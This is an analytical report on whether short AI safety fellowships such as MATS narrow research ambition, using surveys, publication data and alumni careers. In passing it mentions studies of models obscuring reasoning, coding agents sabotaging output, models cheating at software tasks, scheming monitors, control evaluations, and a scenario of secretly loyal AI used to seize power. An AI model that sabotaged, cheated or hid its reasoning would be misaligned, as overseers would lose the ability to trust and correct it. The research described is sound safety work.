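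Benchmarks are rarer than one might expect if fellows only wanted a clear measure of success. A good benchmark takes a lot of work to build, so it may not be an easy option in ten weeks.

The demonstrations fit a short term better. Four of their titles are about whether something can happen, such as whether models can deliberately obscure their reasoning, and one convincing example is enough to show that it can. Measuring how often models would do this in ordinary use takes much longer, and for many safety decisions the frequency matters more. But someone has to establish that a problem is possible before anyone will pay to measure how common it is, so these projects may be a sensible first step.

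Some fellows and mentors also tried to make their experiments less artificial. One summer 2025 project built a more realistic setting for testing whether a coding agent could subtly sabotage its output. Another examined whether earlier findings about misbehaving models held for code and in more natural situations. In Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, a mentor from Redwood Research offered a project on running control evaluations in more complicated settings. These projects suggest that the short term does not push everyone toward the cleanest available experiment.

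A small tool can also save later fellows time that they could spend on harder questions. Petri, which a MATS fellow presented that summer, is an AI agent that looks for misaligned behavior in other models. According to its abstract, a researcher can use it to test a new hypothesis in 10 to 20 minutes instead of spending weeks building an evaluation.

### Experiments, theory and policy

The governance projects that summer were broad, although the fellows had the same ten weeks as those training probes. One fellow wrote a scenario in which the head of a leading AI company uses secretly loyal AI systems to seize power. Another looked for ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if people could still shut AI systems down. A third built a model to forecast how long parties to a treaty pausing AI development could be confident that it would last.

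A governance fellow can take on a question that size because the project doesn't depend on an experiment working, but the answer is hard to check. The power-seizure scenario is its author's "best guess", and nobody can rerun it to see whether it comes out the same way. So a fellow could finish a paper on time without settling very much.

GovAI's fellows have three months, slightly longer than ten weeks. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) and *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some fellows in each cohort entered a field that was new to them, while others extended earlier work. If a fellow had already spent two years on a subject, the fellowship would be only the last three months of a much longer project, and the title of the resulting policy paper would not show that.

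The main difficulty with theory projects is finishing them in one term. MATS says its autumn 2026 theory track aims for durable conceptual progress, and it seeks people willing to take on problems where finding the right formalization is part of the work. It says theory usually takes longer than empirical work, and it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the program ends. Fellows must still produce something concrete by the end of the term, such as a technical report or a formal result.

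The five theory posters from 2025 look like work in progress. Two have titles that begin with "Toward" or "Towards", and the abstract of one of these ends with open problems. That is a respectable result for ten weeks of theory, but an employer or journal may be less impressed by it than by a finished experiment, so a fellow who needs a job in the spring has a reason to choose an experiment.

Theory mentors can also divide a large agenda into smaller projects. At the Alignment Research Center, which is trying to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically, most fellows work on more than one project during their stay, and some work with more than one mentor. Each project might look small on a list, even though the agenda is among the more ambitious in the field.

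The deadline seems to affect projects differently in different fields. Experimental fellows mostly narrow their scope, governance fellows accept less certain conclusions, and theorists leave their work unfinished. "Small, clean problem" describes the experimental projects best, but because these are the majority at MATS, it is easy to assume the phrase describes all projects equally well.

### The charge of drift, and the program's reply

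In a 2024 postmortem of AI alignment, John Wentworth, a researcher who works mainly on theory, compared the field to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight. He argued that researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress, whether or not those are the ones that need to be solved. Results on these easier problems bring researchers funding and colleagues, and the field gradually fills with similar work.

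A short fellowship could plausibly make this worse, since fellows have ten weeks to produce a presentable result. The small number of theory projects is consistent with this criticism, but it could also reflect a shortage of theory mentors or a judgment by MATS that experiments on current models are more useful.

The same worry has come up about PIBBSS, a somewhat longer fellowship with a different purpose, which is to bring academics from other disciplines into AI safety. Its 2024 program ran from June to September. PIBBSS reported advances in mechanistic interpretability and attributed more sophisticated and complete results to more senior fellows. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor feared that the program was moving away from riskier "blue sky" research toward mainstream interpretability. The donor thought the change might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needs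 somewhere for "weird ideas" to go. A recent PIBBSS mentor who works on mechanistic interpretability disputed this.

If PIBBSS did drift, a ten-week deadline was not the cause. Funders' preferences, the fellows' seniority and the arrival of much more capable models to experiment on could all explain it, and they apply to MATS too. A longer term would then change the mix of projects less than Wentworth's argument might suggest.

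MATS responds to complaints about its mix of topics by saying that it supports a portfolio. Rocket and colleagues explain that one mentor's value depends on who else is in the program, and that a varied group should still contribute something if some of its agendas fail. MATS also tries to avoid steering the field by accident. It had about 60 fellows that winter, compared with roughly 500 technical researchers in the whole field, so taking too many mentors with one style of research could change the field's makeup.

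However, a program can cover a wide range of topics with projects that are all about the same size. Ten mentors with ten different agendas could each give their fellows a bounded ten-week experiment. Such a program could withstand the failure of one agenda, but it would be poorly prepared if the important questions take two years to answer.

MATS also says that it can only support the mentors it can find. After the winter 2023-24 cohort, a commenter who worked in AI policy argued that the program had too much interpretability and too little governance. MATS replied that it had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and one was interested. For the two programs after winter 2023-24, it had approached 25, and seven were interested. It suggested that other governance fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and that some policy researchers might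 not want to be associated with the alignment community in Berkeley.

This is a good answer for governance, but the commenter reasonably replied that MATS selects both its mentors and its fellows, so it can't treat their interests as outside its control. The commenter added that ERA was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance that year. The eight governance posters in summer 2025 came from seven mentors, so the shortage was real, but MATS could do something about it.

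A more direct defense of tractable work is that time may be short. In 2023 MATS said that since the previous summer it had been trying to run as much safety research in parallel as was prudent, given the mentors and fellows available. It agreed that slower research, with each step building carefully on the last, would make more sense if advanced AI were further away. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years can therefore accept much of Wentworth's description and still prefer many short projects. The disagreement is then partly about how much time is left, which counting project topics doesn't help resolve.

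### Projects that never reached the list

Suppose two programs each publish a list of 40 projects, 30 of them narrow. In the first program, fellows proposed only those 40 ideas, and mentors accepted them all. In the second, fellows proposed 100 ideas, most of them ambitious, and mentors rejected 60 because they would take too long. The deadline had a large effect on which projects the second program ran and no visible effect on the first, but the two lists look the same. Telling the programs apart would require the rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them, which programs don't publish.

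Even the rejected ideas would not show every project that the term length excludes, because many applicants will never propose a two-year project to a ten-week program. Mentors whose research takes longer may also decide not to apply, which would look to MATS like a shortage of suitable mentors.

Occasionally an abstract mentions that a project changed course. In summer 2025, two fellows were building monitors to detect scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They first trained the monitors on examples of sabotage and tested them on models cheating at software tasks, then switched to synthetic training data and to test cases whose correct labels they could be very confident about. The abstract doesn't give the reason for the switch. It may have improved the research, since a monitor's score means little if the labels are wrong, or it may have removed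 the hard cases that a monitor most needs to catch.

It is just as hard to tell from a list whether a narrow project helps with a large question. Another fellow that summer studied how to confine a dangerous ability to one part of a model, so that developers could switch that part off. The fellow used the ability to handle French as a stand-in. This ability is nearly ideal for a ten-week project because it is harmless and easy to test, and French text is plentiful. Anyone coding this list for small, clean problems would count the project as one, even though the method was meant for dangerous abilities.

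If developers could remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen without damaging the rest, they could release much more capable models safely. Removing knowledge of French may be too easy a test, since French is fairly simple to separate from other text, while dangerous biology overlaps with the ordinary biology that doctors and students need. The fellow planned to extend the work to realistic domains. Unless someone does, the experiment is mostly a result about French, but it was a sensible first step if the method works in those domains.

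## What fellows and mentors report at the end of a term

Fellows and mentors know which ideas they dropped and why, so it makes sense to ask them. MATS surveys both groups and published detailed results for two consecutive terms, summer 2023 and winter 2023-24.

### Who answered, and when

Rocket, Gil and colleagues wrote the program's own published retrospective for summer 2023, when 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors for eight weeks. The winter term had 63 fellows and 23 mentors.

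Fellows filled in one survey at the start of each term and another at the end. In winter, 56 of the 63 fellows answered the final survey. Mentors rated their fellows halfway through that term and described their own experience of mentoring. Rocket and colleagues don't report how many mentors replied, but their percentages are consistent with about 19 or 20 replies from the 23 mentors.

The larger problem is that MATS staff wrote the questions, collected the answers and published the results, and the winter report ends with an appeal for donations. MATS could also tell who had given which answer. It paired each fellow's first and last surveys, and in summer it went back to a fellow who had valued the program's coaching at $40,000 to check that the figure wasn't a typo. Most winter fellows applied for an extension, which MATS awards, and an applicant might hesitate to report that the term had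 pushed them onto an unimportant problem.

MATS used fellows' ratings of returning mentors to help decide how many fellows each mentor would get in a later program with about 80 places, so fellows who liked their mentor had a reason to rate them generously.

Fellows' overall satisfaction ratings are so high that they are almost useless for judging projects, and a fellow can enjoy ten weeks in Berkeley despite having worked on the wrong problem. On average, fellows put their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.9 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 9.2 that winter. By summer 2025 the average rating was 9.4 and the median was 10, according to MATS.

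### What mentors hoped for

MATS asked the winter mentors what they had hoped to get out of mentoring and what they got. For most benefits, the two sets of answers matched closely. Slightly more mentors reported helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience than had hoped to. But far fewer reported progress on their own research agendas than had hoped for it. Rocket and colleagues put this down mainly to the 16 first-time mentors among the 23, who had hoped for more than they could achieve in ten weeks.

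This is the closest any survey result comes to direct evidence that a term is too short for the research mentors care about. But some shortfall was likely even if every project was well chosen, because almost any mentor who turns up will help a newcomer, while an agenda advances only if the research works. Many fellows were also developing their own ideas with a mentor's guidance, so their results may have had little to do with the mentor's agenda. MATS also asked about hopes in the past tense, so some mentors may have been recalling in March what they had wanted in January.

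The survey may have come too early to capture some benefits, which can take a term or more to appear. One mentor credited an earlier cohort with a line of research on steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, had found a researcher from the previous cohort to hire for her research agenda.

If MATS is right about first-time mentors, the seven returning mentors should have come closer to getting what they hoped for. MATS could check this with the answers it already has. The result would be useful because mentors who learn that ten weeks won't advance their research agenda may offer a smaller piece of it next time, or may treat the term as training and stop expecting much research. One winter mentor already valued mentoring more than the research output, and thought the experience had sped up their development as a mentor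 by perhaps three to six months.

Other mentors got research they would not have had otherwise. One said a project on benchmarking interpretability methods was getting done only because of MATS. Adrià Garriga-Alonso reported progress on ideas "that I think are important but didn't have time for".

### Why fellows worried less about publications

MATS asked fellows at the start and end of both terms what obstacles they faced to a successful research career in AI safety. Their publication record was the most common answer at the end of both terms. The share of fellows who named it rose to 75% over the summer 2023 term and fell to a little above 60% over the winter term.

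Rocket and colleagues inferred that winter fellows had "focused more deliberately on a publishable project" and had spent less time changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish, which matched the researchers' own informal impressions. If they are right, MATS fellows moved noticeably toward projects that produce a paper within about six months. Such projects can still be large and important, but fellows who change direction less may hold on to weak ideas for longer.

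The trouble is that the two terms differed in many other ways.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of main phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Returning mentors | 10 of 15 | 7 of 23 |
| Students among fellows | About a third | 48% |
| Preparation | Month of remote training for all | Month of remote training in Nanda's stream |
| Staff support | Optional coaching | Research managers, with regular check-ins |
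| Mechanistic interpretability | About a fifth of projects | 37% of talks |
| Fellows naming publication record at the end | 75% | Over 60% |
| Change during the term | Rose | Fell |

The two extra weeks are probably the simplest alternative explanation. By the earlier estimate, a ten-week term gives fellows nearly 40% more research time than an eight-week term, so a fellow with the same project would get closer to a paper. This explanation has the opposite implication for scope, because winter fellows would have been under less pressure to cut their projects down. The month of training before the summer term may have made up some of the difference, although many fellows skipped much of the shared course.

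The change in mentors may also explain the difference, since only six took part in both terms. After the summer term, MATS explained that some mentors deliberately played down output and encouraged fellows to change direction often, to develop the fellows' research taste. If fewer winter mentors took that approach, fellows would have changed direction less without deciding to aim for a paper.

The summer survey gives this some support. Among fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who credited the mentor with more of the program's value were more likely to have stopped seeing their publication record as an obstacle by the end. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that mentors were especially valuable to fellows who managed to publish. Fellows who credited the mentor with less were more likely to report getting better at developing theories of change. So mentors may have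 helped most with producing a paper, while fellows learned more elsewhere about why the work mattered. These correlations are based on self-reports from at most 60 people, so they are weak evidence.

A different intake could also have produced the change, but only if the winter fellows were faster at turning work into papers. MATS was tracking the same people over a term, so a cohort that arrived with more publications would have started lower rather than fallen further. The winter fellows may have been faster, because MATS introduced a coding test for some applicants that winter, and 40% of the accepted fellows got a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants.

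Neel Nanda's fellows had a head start from their research sprint, but Nanda also ran a sprint before the summer term. The head start could therefore help explain the difference between the terms only if the sprint supplied a larger share of the winter cohort than of the summer one.

Some fellows may have stopped worrying about publications without having written anything. A larger share of the winter cohort went on to an extension, which would give them months to finish a paper. It is unclear how many of them knew they would be extended when they answered the final survey.

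Finally, the difference could be partly chance, since fifteen percentage points is about eight people in a group of 56. Like publication record, software engineering experience became a more common obstacle in summer and a less common one in winter. Rocket and colleagues thought that randomness in who got in could easily explain the pattern for software engineering. The same caution should apply to publications unless the change there was much larger.

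MATS's explanations for the two changes are also oddly different. It suggested that the number rose in the summer because fellows had learned about obstacles they used to underestimate, noticed new ones after overcoming others, or switched career paths. None of these reasons concerns their projects, yet MATS credited the projects when the number fell.

A more deliberate choice of publishable projects may have contributed to the fall, but the longer term and the new mentors seem enough to explain it. MATS could narrow down the causes by comparing only the fellows of the six mentors who took part both times. For later terms, it could also use research managers' weekly notes to count how often fellows changed projects.

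Most fellows in both cohorts finished the term believing that their publication record was holding them back, which gives them a reason to prefer a project that will produce a paper. Alumni also value MATS partly as a credential. In a MATS survey of 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their resume and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

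### Gains in skill, and forecasts of papers

In winter, fellows rated four of their own abilities out of 10 at the start and end of the term. Their mentors rated the same four abilities halfway through.

| Ability | Fellows' average gain | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (technical skill in their own area) | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth (knowledge of major research agendas) | +1.93 | 6.9 |
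| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 7.0 |

On the scale for taste, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. The average gain of 1.35 points is nearly half the distance between them, which would be impressive for ten weeks if it were accurate.

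Theory of change had the smallest of the four gains. It also came last in summer, when MATS asked fellows only at the end how much they had improved. They rated their improvement 5.9 for theory of change, 7.2 for technical skill and 6.9 for choosing and adjusting a research direction. This would make sense if fellows spent the term carrying out projects and had little time to think about which were worth doing. But a point doesn't represent the same amount of improvement on every scale, so the order of the gains is weak evidence.

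One winter fellow found it much harder to set aside half a day for the strategy discussions as "deadlines loomed". In summer, some mentors told fellows to put their research ahead of the research plan and its theory of change. One summer fellow had become more realistic about research agendas, after thinking up "too grand agendas off the bat". Fitting a project to a short term would teach that. The fellow considered the change an improvement, and it may well have been, but someone who had only lowered their ambitions might describe it the same way.

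Self-ratings can be wrong in either direction. People who learn more about a field often discover how little they knew, so they may rate themselves lower at the end. MATS gave this as one reason why some scores fell. A former fellow who read the summer results suggested that such declines could be real, since MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and neglect the rest. Fellows may also rate themselves too highly because they have just given ten weeks to a program and would like to believe it worked. There was no comparison group, and 37% of winter fellows expected that they would otherwise have been doing alignment research elsewhere, with or without a mentor, where they would presumably have learned something too.

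MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that mentors' general impression of a fellow accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in their ratings in four later cohorts. MATS also reports that the average overall rating in those cohorts stayed between 7.2 and 7.5. Mentors probably judge fellows against what they expect in one term. If so, their ratings would stay much the same even if projects became half as ambitious.

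Mentors assessed 56 winter fellows and thought 43 could write a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organization. They made these judgments around week 5, and they were judging ability, because MATS asked what each fellow was likely to be able to achieve "if they wanted to". A mentor could think a fellow capable of writing a paper without expecting it to come from the current project or to be about anything important.

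### How much research managers add

Winter was the first main phase in which MATS offered mostly research management instead of optional coaching. It had tried the idea with Ethan Perez's fellows the previous autumn. Each week a staff member asked them how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, who then received a written report. Perez thought these reports gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins.

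In the winter survey, 92% of responding fellows had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that these meetings had helped them accomplish 10% more, and the median mentor gave the same figure for their own work. When Rocket and colleagues asked about time, the median fellow reported ten additional productive hours.

These answers aren't very consistent. Ten percent of the roughly 260 research hours in a term is about 26 hours. Research managers may help fellows use their existing hours better, for instance by getting them to abandon an experiment that isn't working. Or fellows may have had no precise estimate and picked a round number.

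Even 26 hours is only about three working days, which is enough to rerun an experiment with a better control but not to take on a question that needs six months instead of ten weeks. A research manager could have a much larger effect in the first two weeks by influencing which project the fellow chooses. Pivotal's fellows meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with scoping, among other things.

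It is unclear whether that help makes projects better or just smaller. None of the four standard questions in Perez's trial was about whether the project was still worth doing, and a manager whose job is to keep work on track may favor projects that are easy to keep on track. In the winter meetings, however, one fellow was encouraged to think about theory of change, and another valued being able to question the direction of the work.

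Some winter mentors didn't have a research manager, so MATS could have compared their streams with the others. The comparison would have been rough, because those mentors may have differed in other ways, but better than asking people to imagine the term without the help they received.

### Asking about the abandoned project

No published survey question covers whether a fellow gave up a more important problem. The closest one is about obstacles to the fellow's career, and one winter fellow had to write in "research taste" under "other". Only 8 of 56 winter fellows thought they had too much work. Their projects may already have been cut to fit the term, or they may have liked working long hours.

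MATS could add something like this to the final survey:

At the end of the term, fellows say whether they dropped or avoided a project that they thought would do more to reduce risks from AI than the one they worked on. Those who did describe it in two or three sentences and choose the main reason from a list: it would have taken longer than the term; they wanted a result they could publish; they lacked the data, compute or skills; their mentor preferred another project; an early test went badly; or they came to think it mattered less. Fellows also say which project they would have chosen if they had known in week 1 that they would have another six months.

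The reasons are essential because dropping an idea after a bad early test is good research practice, and counting it as harm caused by the deadline would be a mistake. The word "avoid" includes ideas that fellows never proposed.

Memory would still be a problem. After ten weeks on one project, a fellow may have persuaded themselves that the alternative was never any good. Others will idealize it because they never had to deal with its problems. MATS could reduce both errors by having fellows write down their best few ideas in week 1, with a guess at how much each would matter. Researchers who don't know which idea the fellow chose could then rate them all. Mentors should answer the same questions separately, because they may have ruled out projects that the fellow never heard about.

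Someone outside MATS should collect the answers after MATS has decided who gets an extension. A single cohort would be enough for a rough estimate. If 14 of 56 fellows reported giving up a more important project because of the length of the term, the rate for similar cohorts would probably be between about 16% and 38%.

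## What publication counts and alumni careers show

End-of-term surveys miss most of what fellows produce, because papers appear months later and careers take years. Around the start of 2026, MATS had counted 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations. By August 2026, it had supported more than 630 researchers, who had coauthored more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations.

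### Papers per researcher

Both sets of totals give about 0.34 papers per researcher, but this does not mean that two in three fellows never publish. In May 2026, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gave publication figures for people from five cohorts. The table combines each main phase with the extension that followed it.

| Cohort | People tracked | Share with a publication | Average citations per person |
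|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| Early 2026 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

About three-quarters of the MATS fellows from summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 have published something. The number of papers per fellow is much lower, probably mainly because fellows share authorship. If three fellows write a paper together, each has a publication, but they add only one paper to the total.

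Recent cohorts also lower the ratio. The 630 researchers probably include the 120 fellows of summer 2026, who had barely finished when MATS published the total. Excluding them raises the ratio to about 0.42, and also excluding the 87 people from early 2026 raises it to about 0.51. The overall ratio has stayed near 0.34 because MATS adds new fellows about as fast as earlier ones finish papers.

The ratio overstates what a ten-week term produces, though, because fellows finish many papers during extensions or in later jobs, and MATS doesn't separate these papers from the rest. According to MATS, three-quarters of the spring 2024 extension fellows published in some form.

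Paper counts also don't reflect how large a question each paper addresses. A paper that took three weeks of experiments counts as much as one that took three years, and a fellow who splits a substantial result into three papers triples the count. If the short term pushes fellows toward small problems, the number of papers might well go up.

### What citations reward

Researchers mostly cite work they can use or have to mention because it is close to their own. A small, clean result is easy to cite for either reason, because other people can describe it in a sentence, repeat it on a newer model or try to beat its score. A long study with a complicated answer is harder to use in these ways, even if it changes the minds of the few people who read it closely.

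Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a topic. If researchers publish 300 papers a year on a popular topic and 5% of them cite a certain result, that result gets 15 citations a year. On a neglected topic with ten papers a year, a result that half of them cite gets only five, although it matters far more to its area.

A heavily cited paper can be important even if its experiment was simple. Dozens of groups may build on such an experiment because the field needed it, and it could then be the most useful thing a cohort produced.

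A few papers also account for much of MATS's citation total. Around the start of 2026, MATS reported an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers had at least 37 citations each and the rest, more than 110 of the 150, had at most 37. The average was about 49. By August it had risen to about 79. New papers rarely collect many citations in their first months, so most of the 9,600 additional citations probably went to older papers.

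In 2023, people were already arguing about whether MATS favored this kind of work. About a third of that summer's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a commenter worried that the program was concentrating on projects with "clearer feedback loops and legibility" at the expense of speculative and neglected ones. MATS replied that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. It supports more speculative agendas mainly in case one of them leads to a new paradigm.

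MATS and the commenter therefore agree that the program favors projects with quick feedback, but disagree about whether it should. Citation counts can't show which of them is right, because projects with quick feedback would probably be cited more either way.

### Where alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) answered. It published the results that September. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

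The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Of about 157 alumni, 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share would be 36% if no nonrespondents were doing any, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably much closer to 90% than to 36%, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the survey.

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose posts seldom add much to a citation count. When it came to whether they would have published the same work without the program, 78% answered "possibly not" or "probably not", but combining those two answers overstates how certain they were. Only 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better.

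Just over half of respondents had passed the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how it had helped, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognize. 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

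One criticism related to project size came from an alum who had left a job as a machine learning engineer. They thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying, because the job had "harder technical problems" than the faster-paced work at MATS. Another alum thought the research proposal and short talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

In the 2025 alumni survey, MATS could match 106 of the 123 respondents to a cohort. About 64% of those reported a publication since the program, and about a third reported a paper at a top conference. The survey's employment figures are less useful because they are inconsistent. The table puts at least 90% of most cohorts at AI safety organizations, while the accompanying text gives 50% to 80% or more.

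Even reliable employment figures would show little about whether alumni work on ambitious problems. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organizations strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. A fellow who has just carried out a small, clean project well is a good candidate for such a job, so one would expect high employment even if the term narrowed fellows' ambitions.

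The interviews also suggest that fellows worry too much about publishing. Employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they knew, more than publications. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A larger project in which the fellow made more of the decisions might therefore help them get a job, even if it produced no paper by the end of the term.

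### Going on to a second fellowship

Christopher Clay compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* About 80% were still working in AI safety, close to the share MATS reports for its own alumni. But Clay produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgment, without formally defining work in AI safety. Some of the profiles belonged to people still in a fellowship. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay calls it a rough indication.

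Clay's figures on repeat fellowships needed less judgment. 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset. The rate was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a difference too large to explain by chance. Clay thought the overall rate did not "feel enormously efficient", since these fellowships are meant to lead straight to a job.

A commenter found the same figure unremarkable, reasoning that if a fellowship provides money and mentorship for a career change, some people will need about three months and others about six. This seems the better explanation for most repeat fellows. Someone who does ten weeks at ERA and then twelve at GovAI has had about five months, which is not excessive for entering a new field. Giving them the second place would be wasteful if a newcomer would have gained much more from it, which depends on who the program turned away.

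The difference between MATS and ERA also comes partly from labeling. A MATS fellow who needs another six months can apply for an extension, which Clay would not count as a second fellowship.

The choice of projects depends heavily on whether the extra months continue earlier work or start something new. By the earlier estimate, fellows in two separate ten-week terms have about 13 weeks for research, divided between two questions. In a single twenty-week term, they would choose, plan and present only once, leaving about 15.5 weeks for one question. Someone who does two fellowships in a row could therefore produce two small projects despite having had time for a larger one. Clay's dataset doesn't record whether people kept the same question when they moved.

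### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Most fellows were promising before they arrived. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 15% in winter 2023-24 to 5.7% in summer 2026, when it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. In practice, applicants need some research output to get in, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with the head of MATS.

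Fellows' applications also predict who will publish later. Given one fellow who published after the program and one who didn't, MATS could tell which was which from application data 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. The true accuracy is probably lower, because MATS tested its predictions on the same small groups it used to make them. For the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was a score for the applicant's existing publication record.

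How much MATS raises the share of fellows who publish depends on how many would have published anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of the 429 applicants for winter 2023-24 would have published safety research within two years without MATS. If mentors had chosen fellows at random, about nine of the 63 fellows (14%) would have come from that group. If mentors were good at spotting such people and chose 30 of them, the share would have been 48%. The actual share with a publication is about 65%, so MATS might have raised it by 51 percentage points in the first case or 17 in the second.

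Rocket and colleagues found that 37% of that winter's fellows expected they would have done alignment research without the fellowship, while 21% expected they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Those 21% would probably have published much less safety research, at least that year.

Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, says the program emphasizes speeding up researchers' development over converting people to AI safety, because training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. If he is right, the benefit could be large in the first year and much smaller by the fourth, when people who entered the field by another route have caught up.

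Clay used the term "Golden Egg" for a fellowship's effect on who enters the field, and asked for help studying it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no one who had taken up the request.

MATS could track the waitlisted applicants who were never admitted and compare them with its fellows. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants highly enough for an offer or the waiting list, and 63 of them were waitlisted. With groups of this size, a difference in publication rates of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Mentors also presumably preferred the applicants who got offers, so some of any difference would come from selection.

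A lottery among applicants whom mentors rated about equally would remove that second problem. Kidd has discussed randomizing admission and imagined having results after 6 to 18 months. MATS might lose a few people its mentors slightly preferred, but that loss seems small because applications predict mentors' later ratings so poorly.

### Whether alumni take on harder problems

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter asked which research outputs and fellows MATS considered most valuable. MATS replied that it expected more impact from fellows' later research and careers than from their work during the program. This argument is strong because ten weeks is a small part of a career, so a fellow who spends them on a minor question and later does important work has lost very little.

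The commenter agreed about careers but thought that good research during the term was still a decent sign of potential. They made an exception for fellows who do excellent work on ready-made projects from their mentor.

MATS's argument also depends on fellows moving on from small problems. They might instead keep choosing small problems because they learn that these lead to papers and jobs.

The alumni who described their plans to MATS in 2024 had different goals. One had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the "quicker, tractable ones". Another was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project, and a third wanted to work out how to break neural networks into parts, as a foundation for much of the alignment research that would follow. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, which is ambitious, though the staff of a startup can still work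 on narrow questions.

A proper test would compare each person's fellowship project with their main project about three years later. MATS could write short, anonymous descriptions of both projects. Researchers who don't know which came first would then judge how long each would take, how likely it was to fail and how much the answer would matter. The sample should include people who published nothing and people who left the field, because otherwise it would miss those who took on a hard problem and got nowhere.

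Most researchers take on larger problems as they gain experience and colleagues, so an increase alone would prove little. MATS would need the same comparison for applicants who narrowly missed a place and entered the field another way. If alumni moved to harder problems more often than those applicants did, MATS would have good evidence that a modest first project does no lasting harm. It should also look separately at the most ambitious alumni, since Rocket and colleagues expect most of the program's impact to come from a few people.

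The 6 to 18 months that Kidd had in mind would be too short for this. An alum who had started on a three-year problem might have no papers by then and would look less successful than one who had finished three small projects.

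## Projects followed from the first weeks to publication

Early posts, acknowledgments and experiment dates from a few fellowship projects show roughly what the fellows had when the main phase ended and what they added afterwards, which a count of papers leaves out.

### Sparse autoencoders, summer 2023

Language models are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS fellow in summer 2023, and four colleagues studied whether a sparse autoencoder could separate them.

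A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. It takes the list of numbers a model computes at one layer, **x**, and translates it into another, usually longer list, **c**, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from **c**. If **x̂** is the rebuilt list, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first part grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second grows when too many entries are active at once, and α sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will then correspond to something a person can name, such as legal terms or words beginning with "w".

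Much of the groundwork came before the term. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had shown that the method could recover known features from artificial data. Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated that experiment in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They listed their plans for the run-up to MATS, including trying small language models and testing whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons. About two weeks later, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported success with very small models. Cunningham therefore started the fellowship with working code and an already narrow question. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the Conjecture report, became a co-author of the new paper.

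The project produced its main result during the program. In *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a post from the summer 2023 cohort, one language model read passages that activated a feature and described what they had in common. Another model used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Cunningham tested two parts of a 70-million-parameter model, and in both, sparse autoencoder features scored higher than neurons, random directions and features from two standard statistical methods.

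The evidence was still thin. The tests covered 40 to 150 features per method, and in one part of the model Cunningham had tried only one autoencoder. In the other part, the usual score showed no advantage over neurons, and an advantage appeared only when Cunningham scored strongly activating passages and random passages separately. In the post, Cunningham called the findings "somewhat preliminary" and hoped to make them more robust over the next month or two.

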